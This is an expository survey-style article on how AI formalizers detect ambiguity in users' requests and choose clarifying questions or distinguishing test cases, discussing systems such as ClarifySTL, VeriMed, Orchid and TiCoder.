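# Interactive clarification of user intent during AI formalization

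## Why a formal specification can miss what the user meant

A formal specification states a program's required behaviour in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers use formal specifications to prove that software does what it should, but most people who want a program describe it in ordinary language. When a language model translates that informal request into a formal specification, it is called the formalizer. The user's intent is what the user wants the program to do, including whatever the request leaves unsaid, and most of the difficulty comes from what is unsaid. The formalizer can fill in these gaps without telling the user, or it can ask. In interactive clarification, the system asks before the specification is final, by showing the user a proposed test case, an example that two readings of the request would treat differently, or a plain question. It then uses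 the answer to determine what the user meant.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example of a seemingly simple request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A human programmer would ask which was meant, or would know from the surrounding project. A language model typically returns `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, a line of Python that keeps one copy of each number in the original order. The code runs without error, but if the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely, it gives the wrong result for every list that contains a repeat.

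A postcondition, a statement of what must be true of a function's result after it runs, can specify the drop-all reading. Lahiri's postcondition begins with `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`, which requires each number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The output [1,2,3,4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input. This line alone would accept an empty list, so another line, `all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`, requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result.

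### Why a proof against the wrong postcondition still succeeds

The example predates Lahiri's article. It appears in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), which took it from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems. The paper shows two postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for the ambiguous description. One fits the drop-all reading. The other, `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))`, checks only that the input and output contain the same number of distinct numbers.

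The keep-one program meets this distinct-count postcondition on every list, since keeping one copy of each number never changes how many distinct numbers there are. A verifier, a tool that tries to prove that code meets a specification on all inputs, would therefore correctly report success. But it would reject the program the drop-all user wanted, because that program returns three distinct numbers for an input with four.

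Let W be the set of input-output pairs that the user would accept, S the pairs that the specification accepts, and P the pairs that the program produces. The verifier proves that P ⊆ S, but the user needs P ⊆ W. The first implies the second if S ⊆ W, which the proof does not establish.

### The basic terms on this example

A specification is sound if it accepts all correct behaviour (W ⊆ S) and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour (S ⊆ W). Fidelity is how closely the two sets match. Soundness is Lahiri's term, and Endres and colleagues call the same property "correctness". They note that the postcondition `true` has this property for any program but is useless, so a specification also needs to be complete. For the drop-all user, the distinct-count postcondition is neither sound nor complete. It rejects the correct output, [1,3,4], and wrongly accepts [1,2,3,4], [7,8,9,10] and the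 unchanged input.

Lahiri's two lines do much better, but they are still incomplete. They accept [1,1,3,4], which no plausible user wants. This is an error in the formalization, and the system can fix it without asking the user. They also accept [4,3,1], but the request does not mention order, and the user may or may not care about it. This is vagueness, which here means that the request omits or gives imprecisely a detail that the specification needs. Ambiguity means that the wording has two or more plausible readings, as "remove duplicates" does.

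A precondition is a condition that the input must meet before the function runs. For this function, it would require a list of integers. That excludes inputs such as a list of lists, which crashes the keep-one program because a Python dictionary cannot take a list as a key. A precondition can also hide a misreading. If the formalizer added the precondition that no number repeats, both readings would agree on every permitted input and either program would pass, but the specification would no longer cover lists with repeated numbers, the case that prompted the request.

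Before asking the user a question, the model proposes candidates, which are programs or formulas that each represent one possible reading of the request. A distinguishing input is a concrete input, or a sequence of events, on which two candidates behave differently. For example, the list [1,2,3,2,4] distinguishes keep-one from drop-all, but [1,2,3] does not because both return it unchanged.

### From tests to domain-specific languages

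Lahiri arranges formal specifications by how much behaviour they pin down.

| Kind | On "remove duplicates" | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | The two lines above, placed in the program as assertions | Evaluates them each time the program runs |
| Logical contract | For every list and every x: x is in the result exactly if x occurs once in the list | Attempts a proof for all inputs |
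| Domain-specific language | The whole behaviour, in a notation made for one kind of task | Generates the program from it |

A test case is the weakest kind of specification. A program that returned [1,3,4] for every input would pass the one in the table. But that test does rule out the keep-one reading, and if the only doubt was between keep-one and drop-all, a single accepted test gives the user most of what they needed. Logical contracts are used in languages built for verification, such as Dafny, F* and Verus, and take more work to write.

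Lahiri's example for the far end of the range is 3DGen, in which several language-model agents translate the prose of internet standards into 3D, a language for describing binary data formats. A compiler then turns each description into a parser in C or Rust, and the system has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats. The compiler's guarantee covers only the step from description to parser. For the earlier step, from standard to description, 3DGen relies on automatically generated tests and uses their results to refine the description. A misreading of the standard that the tests don't catch ends up in the parser.

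Stronger specifications along this range tend to be harder to read. According to *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a systematic review, formal languages remove ambiguity but take more of the analysts' time, and customers may be unable to read the resulting specification. The compromise it reviews is controlled natural language, which restricts the vocabulary and grammar of a language such as English to narrow the meaning of each sentence. Lahiri prefers to combine the levels, using tests to validate postconditions. A user who cannot understand the logical contract in the table can still say whether [1,3,4] is right, and a machine can then check the contract against that answer.

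### Who can say that a specification is right

In March 2026 Lahiri claimed that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source that can settle whether a given output is right. One can test code against a specification, but the specification itself can only be checked against the intent in the user's head. Lahiri works at Microsoft Research and co-wrote much of the work that his article surveys, and the article calls for funding and attention for this line of research. However, his claim doesn't depend on his results. It rests on the argument, which is hard to refute, that any other standard, such as a test suite, is itself a specification, and somebody had to decide its expected outputs.

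Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4 often writes a good specification unaided. It produced correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems in EvalPlus, the Python benchmark they used, and the correct ones caught up to 81% of buggy programs on average. But to obtain these figures, the researchers needed a reference program and a set of tests for each problem, which they treated as the truth about what the user intends. A person typing a new request has neither, and so cannot check a specification the same way. The researchers also state their result for descriptions that are "sufficiently robust", which excludes the requests that need clarification.

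The user is the final authority on intent, but does not seem to be the only evidence of it. When the task is to change existing software, Lahiri himself counts the current code, tests and specifications as part of the intent, and a formalizer can consult these without asking the user. They narrow the possible readings but cannot settle which one is right, since the user may want to change the very behaviour they record.

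Lahiri separates intent formalization from autoformalization, by which he means translating a complete text into formal logic with full fidelity. A prompt is incomplete from the start, so intent formalization may settle only the few points most open to misreading. Others use "autoformalization" more broadly. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2018 and to the automatic translation of mathematics into the languages of proof assistants, programs that check proofs line by line. It surveys 81 papers, including work on planning and knowledge representation that never uses the term, and defines autoformalization as a computing system turning an informal expression into a valid expression of a formal reasoning language that is semantically equivalent to the original by some criterion E.

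They distinguish E from V, a computable check that approximates E. If E covers only the wording of "remove duplicates", a formula that drops every copy of a repeated item and one that keeps a single copy can both pass. If E includes what this user meant, no V computed from the text alone can decide between the two formulas. The broad definition also does not fully cover Lahiri's term, because it admits only target languages that support logical inference, which seems to exclude his plain tests.

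### Why guaranteed-safe AI depends on the specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model and the specification, so a system could cause a harm that the specification omits and still pass verification. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to write a specification without leaving a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended. This gap matters more as systems grow more capable. A measurable proxy for "harm" may track human judgement in normal conditions but diverge from it when a strong optimizer targets the proxy, so the specification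 may need to be highly accurate. Specification is easier for some tasks, such as translating a program from C to Rust, where the old program can serve as most of the specification because the new one has to behave the same way. Where no such reference exists, one of the paper's suggestions is to have AI systems generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ, which would apply the idea of a distinguishing input at a much larger scale. This is a proposal in a position paper and was not tested experimentally there.

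### Where the idea of asking came from

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models wrote specifications. Requirements elicitation means finding out from clients what a system should do, and Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, warn that simply asking them often fails. For example, people tie their shoelaces every day but describe it badly because they learned by watching. People also approve designs they cannot picture. Workers in an airline operations room wanted a space for working together and agreed to an extension of a long tabletop, but once it was installed, its angle made it harder for them to look at documents together.

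Goguen and Linde argue that the client has no ready-made mental model of the system, which is hard to reconcile with Lahiri's point. The client knows the business, the developers know what is technically possible, and requirements come from combining the two, a process they call "necessarily conversational". If they are right, the user's intent does not always exist before a question is asked, and the question may help form it. How much this matters probably depends on the size of the task. Someone who sees [1,3,4] beside [1,2,3,4] very likely knows at once which one they wanted, but it is much less clear that a hospital manager already knows how a scheduling system should treat two emergencies that occur in the same minute.

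In *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) catalogue ways that wording goes wrong. They cite a survey of businesses in which 71.8% of the documents available for requirements analysis were in common natural language and 5.3% in formalized language. They stress the danger of unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind and never notices another. One of their examples is a requirement to shut off pumps if the water level stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. "Above 100" could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over those seconds. The engineers took it to mean the minimum without noticing they had a choice. In a tank with rapid waves, a level swinging between 99 and 105 metres would then never trigger the shut-off, even if the average level was above 100 metres.

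Berry and colleagues admit that they saw no ambiguity in the sentence themselves, not having known about the waves. That is a warning for any system that waits for somebody to feel unsure. (Their vocabulary differs a little from the one used here: they reserve vagueness for words with borderline cases, such as "tall", and treat missing information as one source of ambiguity.)

Some early systems already showed people their interpretations of the input. *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, a specification language from the 1990s, translates restricted English into a knowledge base, and its description recommends showing domain specialists a paraphrase of each analysed sentence in the same restricted English. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, in which a solver derives a program that provably satisfies given logical formulas,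 so any mistake in the formulas carries over into the program. Other synthesis research contributed a way to choose what to ask a person. The machine finds an input on which two candidate programs disagree, asks for the right output, discards the programs that got it wrong, and repeats.

Language models made it easy to produce candidate specifications from plain English. Lahiri traces intent formalization to the first neural code generators and to TiCoder, a 2022 system that asks the user to accept or reject generated tests. At that time, coding tools suggested a few lines and the developer read each one. Agents now write whole features, and some users never open the code, so the specification may be the last place where a person compares the software with what they wanted.

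### The steps of clarification

The full procedure has six steps. We can judge each step by how much closer it brings the specification to the user's intent and how much effort it takes from the user.

1. Detect what is unclear. On "remove duplicates" the system should find the fate of repeated numbers, and perhaps the order of the result.
2. Choose a question. A clarifying question is any query that the system puts to the user before it fixes the specification, and a proposed test to accept or reject counts as one. Asking about [1,2,3] would waste the user's time.
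3. Take the answer. In many experiments a simulated user gives it: a program or model that stands in for a person and usually answers from a hidden reference solution. Such a stand-in has the right answer to hand and never loses patience, so its results cannot show how well people would do.
4. Decide whether to stop. Researchers often set a question budget, the largest number of clarifying questions the system may ask on one task. An unanswered doubt about order may not be worth a second interruption.
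5. Write the specification, so that the answer about one list becomes a rule for all lists.
6. Check it for soundness and completeness. Where a benchmark supplies reference answers, a common score is pass@1, the share of tasks on which the single program or specification that the system returns first is correct.

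## Finding what is unclear in the request

The system has to work out whether a request has a gap before it can ask the user anything. If it misses a gap, the specification will contain a guess that the user never sees, while asking about a gap that isn't there takes up the user's time on a request that was already clear.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, offer a test for when a gap in a request matters. A request is ambiguous for code generation only if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, and a distinguishing input x for which F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x), where F_I(x) is the output that I calls for. They treat vagueness as a type of ambiguity, so the test covers both. The difficulty is with the word "plausible", because the definition leaves open who must find an interpretation plausible: the user, the model, or an experienced engineer.

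### Asking a model whether the request is clear

The obvious method is to show the request to a language model and ask whether it is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues tried this on Orchid, their benchmark of 1,304 Python tasks. They took clear task descriptions from existing benchmarks and had language-model agents rewrite each one in four ways, adding a single ambiguity each time. Human experts checked about a quarter of the 5,216 rewritten descriptions.

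On the HumanEval tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the descriptions that contained an ambiguous word, but only 50.8% of its flags were correct. On an evenly split set, flagging every description would be correct 50% of the time, and these figures imply that Claude 3.5 also flagged roughly 94% of the clear descriptions. GPT-4 was a little more selective. It flagged 78.7% of the ambiguous descriptions, and 55.2% of its flags were correct.

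Flagging a request as ambiguous is also of little use unless the model can identify what is unclear. On tasks from BigCodeBench, another Python benchmark, Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all the descriptions with ambiguous grammar. But it failed to correctly identify the ambiguous phrase in 73.2% of cases, and it offered plausible interpretations or options for the user to choose between in only 17.1%. The models in this study came out between March 2023 and January 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM Based Code Generation* (2025) suggests that the task is hard because a model would have to understand how its interpretation changes when the text changes. In that paper, too, direct prompting produced irrelevant or inconsistent clarifications.

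The two main ways to detect unclear requests are to train a classifier on examples of clear and unclear requests, or to have the formalizer translate the same request several times and see whether the results agree.

### Training a classifier

The ClarifySTL system turns written requirements for machines such as cars and robots into signal temporal logic (STL). STL formulas specify how measured quantities, such as a car's speed, must behave over time, using numerical thresholds and time windows. G[0,12] means "at every moment in the next 12 seconds", and F[0,12] means "at some moment in the next 12 seconds".

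In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one detector for vagueness and another for ambiguity. They defined three types of vagueness, based on what an STL formula needs (a time window, a number, a logical connective), and two types of ambiguity.

| Type | Clear wording | Unclear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vague time | within [0,10] time units | within the next period of time |
| Vague number | speed exceeds 50 | speed is high |
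| Vague condition | if speed > 50 then brake activates | speed > 50, brake activates |
| Ambiguous reference | x1 exceeds 0.2 and x1 stays high | x1 exceeds 0.2 and it stays high |
| Ambiguous meaning | x2 should stay below 0.5 within 30 seconds after x1 exceeds 0.2 | within the next 30 seconds, if x1 exceeds 0.2, then x2 should stay below 0.5 |

In the last row, the 30 seconds could start now or when x1 crosses 0.2. In the fourth row, "stays high" is vague in both versions by the standard of the second row, which shows how hard it is to write a clean example.

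ClarifySTL first checks a requirement for vagueness, using a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned to name the type of vagueness or pass the requirement as complete. It asks the user about whatever it finds and repeats this until the requirement passes, then checks for ambiguity. For the ambiguity check, Fang and colleagues left another copy of Llama 3 unchanged and used it to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network learns to move ambiguous and clear sentences apart by minimizing max(d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + 1, 0), where d is distance, x is a sentence, x⁺ is the same sentence encoded again with some random noise, and x⁻ is a sentence with the opposite label. This penalty falls to zero once x⁻ is at least 1 further from x than x⁺ is. A final layer gives the probability that the requirement is ambiguous, and the system flags it if that probability exceeds 0.5.

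The detectors needed many labelled examples, so the team built AmbiEval, which contains 9,200. GPT-4o took requirements from two older STL collections and made them unclear, for instance by deleting a time limit or replacing a signal's name with "it". Two people with at least three years' experience of writing STL confirmed that each ambiguous rewrite allowed more than one formula. The team held back 600 vagueness examples and 400 ambiguity examples for testing.

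| Accuracy on AmbiEval | Ambiguity | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Three computer science students, trained in the basics of STL | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| Five prompted general models | 42.6–54.9% | 50.8–67.6% |

The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, so the bottom row may understate what current models can do. They also saw only a few examples in the prompt, while the detectors learned from thousands of the same kind as the test. The ambiguity score may be inflated, because GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous sentences while the clear ones came from the older collections. A detector could therefore gain accuracy just by recognizing GPT-4o's style. Style probably doesn't explain the whole score, since the detector also reached 92.5% and 91.2% on defective requirements identified in the older collections themselves. But those collections are largely synthetic too.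 Templates produced one, and language models wrote most of the other, so we still don't know how well the detector would do on requirements from working engineers.

The students' results are perhaps more informative. After brief training, the students beat every prompted model by more than 11 points on both tasks. The vagueness detector missed about a tenth of the vague requirements that the students caught.

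Some ambiguities go unnoticed by both the user and the system. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for signal x2 to decrease, the system asks for a value, and the user answers 0.5. The requirement now reads "decrease 0.5", the detector classifies it as complete, and the final formula requires x2 < 0.5. If x2 starts at 2.0 and drops by 0.5, it ends at 1.5, which violates the formula. The system never asks whether the user meant a drop *by* 0.5 or *to below* 0.5. The paper's introduction to STL makes a similar mistake. It translates "should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds" as F[1,4](rpm < 2700), which a momentary dip would satisfy. Even specialists in this problem seem to have made the kind of unconscious disambiguation that Berry and colleagues warned about.

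The share of alarms that are false depends on how common unclear requests are. Suppose one requirement in ten is ambiguous, and a detector is right 93% of the time on clear and ambiguous requirements alike. Out of 1,000 requirements, it would flag 93 of the 100 ambiguous ones and 63 of the 900 clear ones, so about four alarms in ten would be false. ClarifySTL lets the user reply that nothing is unclear, and then leaves the requirement unchanged. A false alarm therefore adds only one question, but somebody still has to read and think about it.

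### Comparing several formalizations

Sampling needs no labelled examples. The formalizer translates the same request several times with some randomness, and if the results differ in meaning, the request may have more than one reading. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applies this idea to medical devices in a system called VeriMed.

One VeriMed example is a requirement that gives a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C for dialysate, the fluid used in a dialysis machine. The system first fixes a shared list of variables, so that "temperature" has the same name in every formula. It then asks the model for five separate formalizations. One might read 33 < T < 40, another 33 ≤ T ≤ 40, and a third 33 < T ≤ 40. Because formulas that look different can mean the same thing, the system compares them with a solver, a program that searches for values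 that make a logical formula true.

For each pair of formalizations, ρa and ρb, the solver tries to satisfy two formulas:

- C ∧ ρa ∧ ¬ρb, a state that the first accepts and the second rejects
- C ∧ ρb ∧ ¬ρa, a state that the second accepts and the first rejects

The formulas C ∧ ρa ∧ ¬ρb and C ∧ ρb ∧ ¬ρa describe the states that one formalization accepts and the other rejects, where C stands for background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. If neither formula has a solution, the two formalizations agree on every possible state. Both formulas have to be checked, because one formalization may accept everything that the other does and more. For example, if ρa is 33 < T < 40 and ρb is 33 ≤ T ≤ 40, the first search finds nothing, but the second finds T = 33 or T = 40. Any such state is a distinguishing input, so this method shows that the formalizations differ and also produces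 a specific case that a person could judge.

VeriMed flagged 12 of 64 dialysis requirements in this way, some because their ranges overlap. The document gives one air-detection threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the formalizations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min.

VeriMed's model then rewrites each flagged requirement until all five formalizations agree, rather than asking the engineer, who reviews the final wording. All 12 flagged requirements converged, leaving none ambiguous. The model now reads its own text consistently, but this is little evidence that it picked the reading the engineer wanted. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they do not directly measure faithfulness to the intended meaning. ClarifySTL also uses sampling, but only after its classifier has flagged a requirement, to locate the ambiguous part and write a question about it.

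When the candidates are ordinary programs, a system can run them on the same inputs and compare their behavior. This check is weaker than a solver's, because two programs may agree on every input tried and still differ on another. Hall and Eiers cite ClarifyGPT (2023) as earlier work that asks clarifying questions to bring out ambiguities during code generation.

Orchid gives some idea of how strongly disagreement between generated programs signals an ambiguous description. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per description and counted how often two of them passed different tests. For GPT-4 on the HumanEval tasks, 14.09% of pairs conflicted when the description was clear and 28.29% when it was ambiguous, so most pairs agreed even on ambiguous descriptions. For Claude 3.5 the rates were 16.83% and 21.16%, a difference hardly large enough to tell clear descriptions from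 ambiguous ones.

### When all the candidates share a wrong reading

The method relies on the samples showing both readings of an ambiguous request, so it misses the ambiguity if they all follow the same one. For example, one Orchid description is "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits." The original task was to return the product of the odd digits only. For 3526, that product is 3 × 5 = 15, but a model given the shorter description will almost certainly multiply all four digits and return 180. All five samples would then return 180, and the detector would report no problem.

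The description may not be ambiguous, since few readers would think of odd digits without a hint. But it still leaves out what the user intended, and comparison won't recover that.

In a less extreme case, the model occasionally produces a second reading. If each sample independently does so with probability p, then all n samples agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 and five samples, this is about 0.59, so the system misses the ambiguity more often than it finds it. With 20 samples, the chance of a miss falls to about 0.12. If p is zero, as it probably is for the odd digits, extra samples add computation without revealing the ambiguity.

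Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, explain how p can be zero for a reasonable reading. They distinguish world ambiguity, which is the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, which is how many of those answers a particular model can produce. The question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, but a model that knows only the later film will give the same answer every time. In their experiments, larger models produced more of the valid answers, but even the strongest averaged well below the full number. They tested question answering and database queries, not formal specifications, but formalizers probably have the same limitation.

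Their own method directly prompts the model to list all the plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified version of the question, and the method keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it in response to that version. This can reveal readings that the model can produce but rarely does, and it filters out ones that the model cannot support, but it can't supply a reading that the model is unable to produce.

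Another option is to sample from several different models, on the theory that they will have different blind spots, but the Orchid results are not encouraging. On the BigCodeBench tasks, programs pooled from five models conflicted in 57.28% of pairs for ambiguous descriptions and 51.04% for clear ones, so most of the extra disagreement from pooling was unrelated to the wording.

### When the candidates differ and the user does not care

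Suppose two candidates for "remove duplicates" both keep one copy of each number. On [1,2,3,2,4], one keeps the first 2 and returns [1,2,3,4], while the other keeps the last 2 and returns [1,3,2,4]. The candidates differ in meaning, so any comparison would flag them, and the request is ambiguous by Yang and colleagues' definition. But if the user only wants to know which numbers occur, both answers are equally good and asking about order is a nuisance.

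It is harder to judge whether the ambiguity in the dialysate range matters. A temperature sensor will rarely read exactly 33°C, and in most software nobody would care whether the range includes that value. In a dialysis machine, the engineer may well want to decide. The solver treats the two cases identically because it only establishes that a difference exists. How much the difference matters depends on what the user will do with the program, which the request often doesn't state either.

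Candidates can also differ because one of them is wrong. This probably explains much of the conflict on clear descriptions in Orchid. For example, one program may crash on an empty list while another doesn't. The system should fix this bug without asking the user, since a test could find it.

### Readers with different knowledge

Sampling one model several times resembles asking one reader the same question repeatedly, but a real requirements document has many readers. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, Nair and Anish (2026) give the example of a requirement that a system provide "real-time analytics on server performance". A system administrator may expect updates every minute, a software engineer may think of milliseconds, and a manager may be content with hourly or daily figures. Each could find the requirement clear. This is pragmatic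 ambiguity, where the meaning depends on the reader's context and knowledge.

One system is designed to imitate readers with different levels of expertise. A language model picks out terms that might be unclear and writes a question about each. The system then searches the rest of the requirements document for answers, and if it finds one for every question, it treats the requirement as clear. This step seems sensible for any clarification system, since it spares users questions they have already answered elsewhere. If questions remain, the system looks for answers in three collections of Wikipedia articles. The "novice" collection contains only articles matching the document's keywords, while the "intermediate" and "expert" collections add progressively more articles from related categories. If the passages from the three collections are too dissimilar, the system flags the requirement.

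Nair and Anish tested this on two American transport specifications. Domain experts had marked 76 of the 288 requirements as pragmatically ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini, the best of four models, had a recall of 0.75 on one document and 0.76 on the other, averaged over the ambiguous and unambiguous classes, with similar precision. The system missed an ambiguous requirement to "detect data submission errors" because the text returned from all three collections was vague in much the same way, so it scored as similar. It also wrongly flagged the "TMS interface format", which an external document defines.

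The simulated readers are crude, since reading more Wikipedia does not give someone a traffic engineer's expertise. Nair and Anish say they want to capture relative differences in knowledge, not model real expertise. Still, the study addresses a weakness of repeated sampling, which does not supply missing knowledge. Berry and colleagues, for example, would not have learned about the waves from being asked five times about their water-level requirement.

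### What people ask about and what they let pass

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, found that people do not reliably ask about ambiguous wording. They studied 100 dialogues from a Minecraft building task, in which an "architect" who can see the target structure instructs a "builder" who cannot. The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions, but of the 40 references that annotators had marked as ambiguous, only one was even loosely related to the subject of a later question. People's questions may therefore be a poor standard for machines that need to ask about ambiguous wording.

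The ambiguity was often harmless. When the architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters what "that" refers to. People let ambiguity pass but asked about missing detail in the task, here called vagueness, with questions such as "what color blocks?" and "how should they be oriented". They also tended to build something first and then ask "like that?".

The language models asked more about ambiguous references than people did and less about missing task details. Of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the Minecraft world, Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question about five, the other models about three at most, and people about none. The comparison is not quite even, because the builder prompt required the models to ask if an instruction was potentially unclear. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the extra questions would have helped. A question might have helped in at least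 one dialogue, where the human builder guessed wrong about what "the previous one" meant and had to rebuild. A model shown the same instruction offered the two possible interpretations.

Guessing is reasonable in Minecraft because the architect sees a misplaced block at once and can correct it in a few words. A wrong guess in a formula is much harder to see, and the user may not be able to read the formula at all. So the fact that a person didn't ask about a phrase is weak evidence that the phrase is clear, and a formalizer that copied human habits would skip some of the most important questions.

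## Choosing test cases that separate the possible readings

Once a system has several candidates that disagree, it needs an input that shows the user the disagreement. This is easy for the two main readings of "remove duplicates", since any list with a repeated number will do. With dozens of candidates, different inputs separate different groups of them, and a poor choice means the user has to answer more questions.

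### Distinguishing inputs in program synthesis

Researchers in program synthesis worked on this problem long before language models wrote code. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) assembled short, loop-free programs from a given set of components. One use was deobfuscating malware, finding a readable program that does the same thing as deliberately tangled code. Checking a candidate against such code takes a lot of work, so the method relies on a few well-chosen examples.

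*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) formally defines the central step. The synthesizer has a finite set X of examples and a candidate program c that fits all of them. It uses a solver to search for another program c′ that also fits X, along with an input x on which c and c′ differ. If the solver finds them, an oracle supplies the right output for x, and adding this example to X rules out at least one of the two programs. If no such c′ exists, every program in the search space that fits X behaves like c, and the synthesizer only has to check that c is correct.

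The oracle can be a person, such as the end user in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017). But this method may require more questions than a person is willing to answer. An input that distinguishes two programs is guaranteed to eliminate only one of them, so narrowing N candidate programs to one could take N − 1 questions.

In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) point out that mainstream programming languages have no reasoning engine that can find distinguishing inputs for arbitrary code. Their system, TiCoder, has a language model write tests, then runs them to see which ones separate the candidates.

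### The TiCoder algorithm

The user provides a description in plain English and the function's header, which gives its name and parameters. TiCoder then works as follows.

1. Sample programs. The language model writes a set G of candidate programs, 100 of them in the experiments, with enough randomness to make them vary.
2. Sample tests. The model writes a set U of tests, 50 in the experiments. Each test (i, o) claims that input i should give output o. Since the function doesn't exist yet, the prompt leaves its body empty and starts an assertion for the model to complete.
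3. Rewrite the tests. TiCoder cuts each test off after its first assertion. It also runs each input through every candidate and adds a new test for each output it observes.
4. Run every test on every program, and record which programs pass, fail or crash.
5. Rank the tests and show the user the top one.
6. Take the answer. PASS means that the test matches the user's intent, FAIL means that it contradicts it, and UNDEFINED means that the question has no proper answer.
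7. Prune. After PASS, TiCoder saves the test and removes every program c with c(i) ≠ o. After FAIL, it removes every program with c(i) = o. After UNDEFINED, it removes nothing.
8. Repeat from step 5 with the remaining programs and tests, until the question budget or the supply of tests runs out.
9. Return the approved tests together with the surviving programs, sorted by how many of the model's tests each one passes.

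The rewriting in step 3 makes up for the model's mistakes. Suppose the model proposes that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,2,3]. No sensible candidate returns that, so the user's answer would eliminate nothing. Running the input through the candidates produces two better tests, with outputs [1,2,3,4] and [1,3,4]. If any candidate is correct, at least one of the rewritten tests is correct.

TiCoder never removes a correct program as long as the user answers correctly. But all correct programs agree on any input that the function has to handle, so a single mistaken PASS or FAIL on such an input removes every one of them. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, who tried the workflow with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question.

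### Why TiCoder prefers an even split

Let a be the number of remaining programs that pass a test and b the number that fail it. TiCoder's ranking score is

score = min(a, b) / max(a, b), or 0 if a and b are both zero.

The score is 1 when the programs split evenly and 0 when they all do the same thing. A PASS removes the *b* programs that failed, and a FAIL removes the *a* programs that passed. Either answer is possible, so a test is only guaranteed to remove as many programs as the smaller group contains. With ten programs, a nine–one split might remove nine or only one, while a five–five split always removes five.

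The even split also leaves fewer programs on average. If each of the ten programs is equally likely to be right, the even split leaves five, while the nine–one test leaves 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.

*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this result by showing that the most informative question is the one whose answer is most uncertain. A program's output on a given input is fixed, so any uncertainty about the answer comes from not knowing which program is right. If a share q of equally likely programs passes a test, a yes/no answer carries −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of information, which is one bit at q = 1/2 but only 0.47 bits for the nine–one split. The paper also proves that choosing the best set of questions is computationally hard in general. Like TiCoder, it uses a greedy method, which picks the best next question without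 planning further ahead.

When Lahiri and colleagues chose each test at random instead of by ranking, the share of correct programs after five answers from a simulated user fell from 85.9% to 71.9% on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems.

### Strings joined by an underscore

In the papers' running example, an MBPP problem, the task is to write a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request doesn't specify how many sequences there may be, or whether the whole string must have this form. According to the reference solution, the user wants the string to be exactly two sequences joined by one underscore, with nothing else.

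The model writes three programs. Program c1 wrongly lets the first part start with a capital letter, c2 wrongly accepts more than two sequences, and c3 is correct. The model also writes three tests. Test t1 is wrong, and only c1 passes it; it could, for example, require True for "Aa_bb". Test t2 requires True for "aa_bb_cc", which is also wrong for this user. Test t3 is correct, and all three programs pass it.

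| Test | c1 | c2 | c3 | Score | Correct answer | Programs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 | FAIL | c2, c3 |
| t2 | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 | FAIL | c3 |
| t3 | passes | passes | passes | 0 | PASS | c1, c2, c3 |

The scores correctly rank t3 last, since no program fails it and a PASS would eliminate nothing. But t1 and t2 tie, even though one answer is enough to choose a program with t2 and not with t1. After a FAIL on t1, the system still has to choose between c2 and c3. Test t2 now splits them one to one and scores 1, so the user answers a second question.

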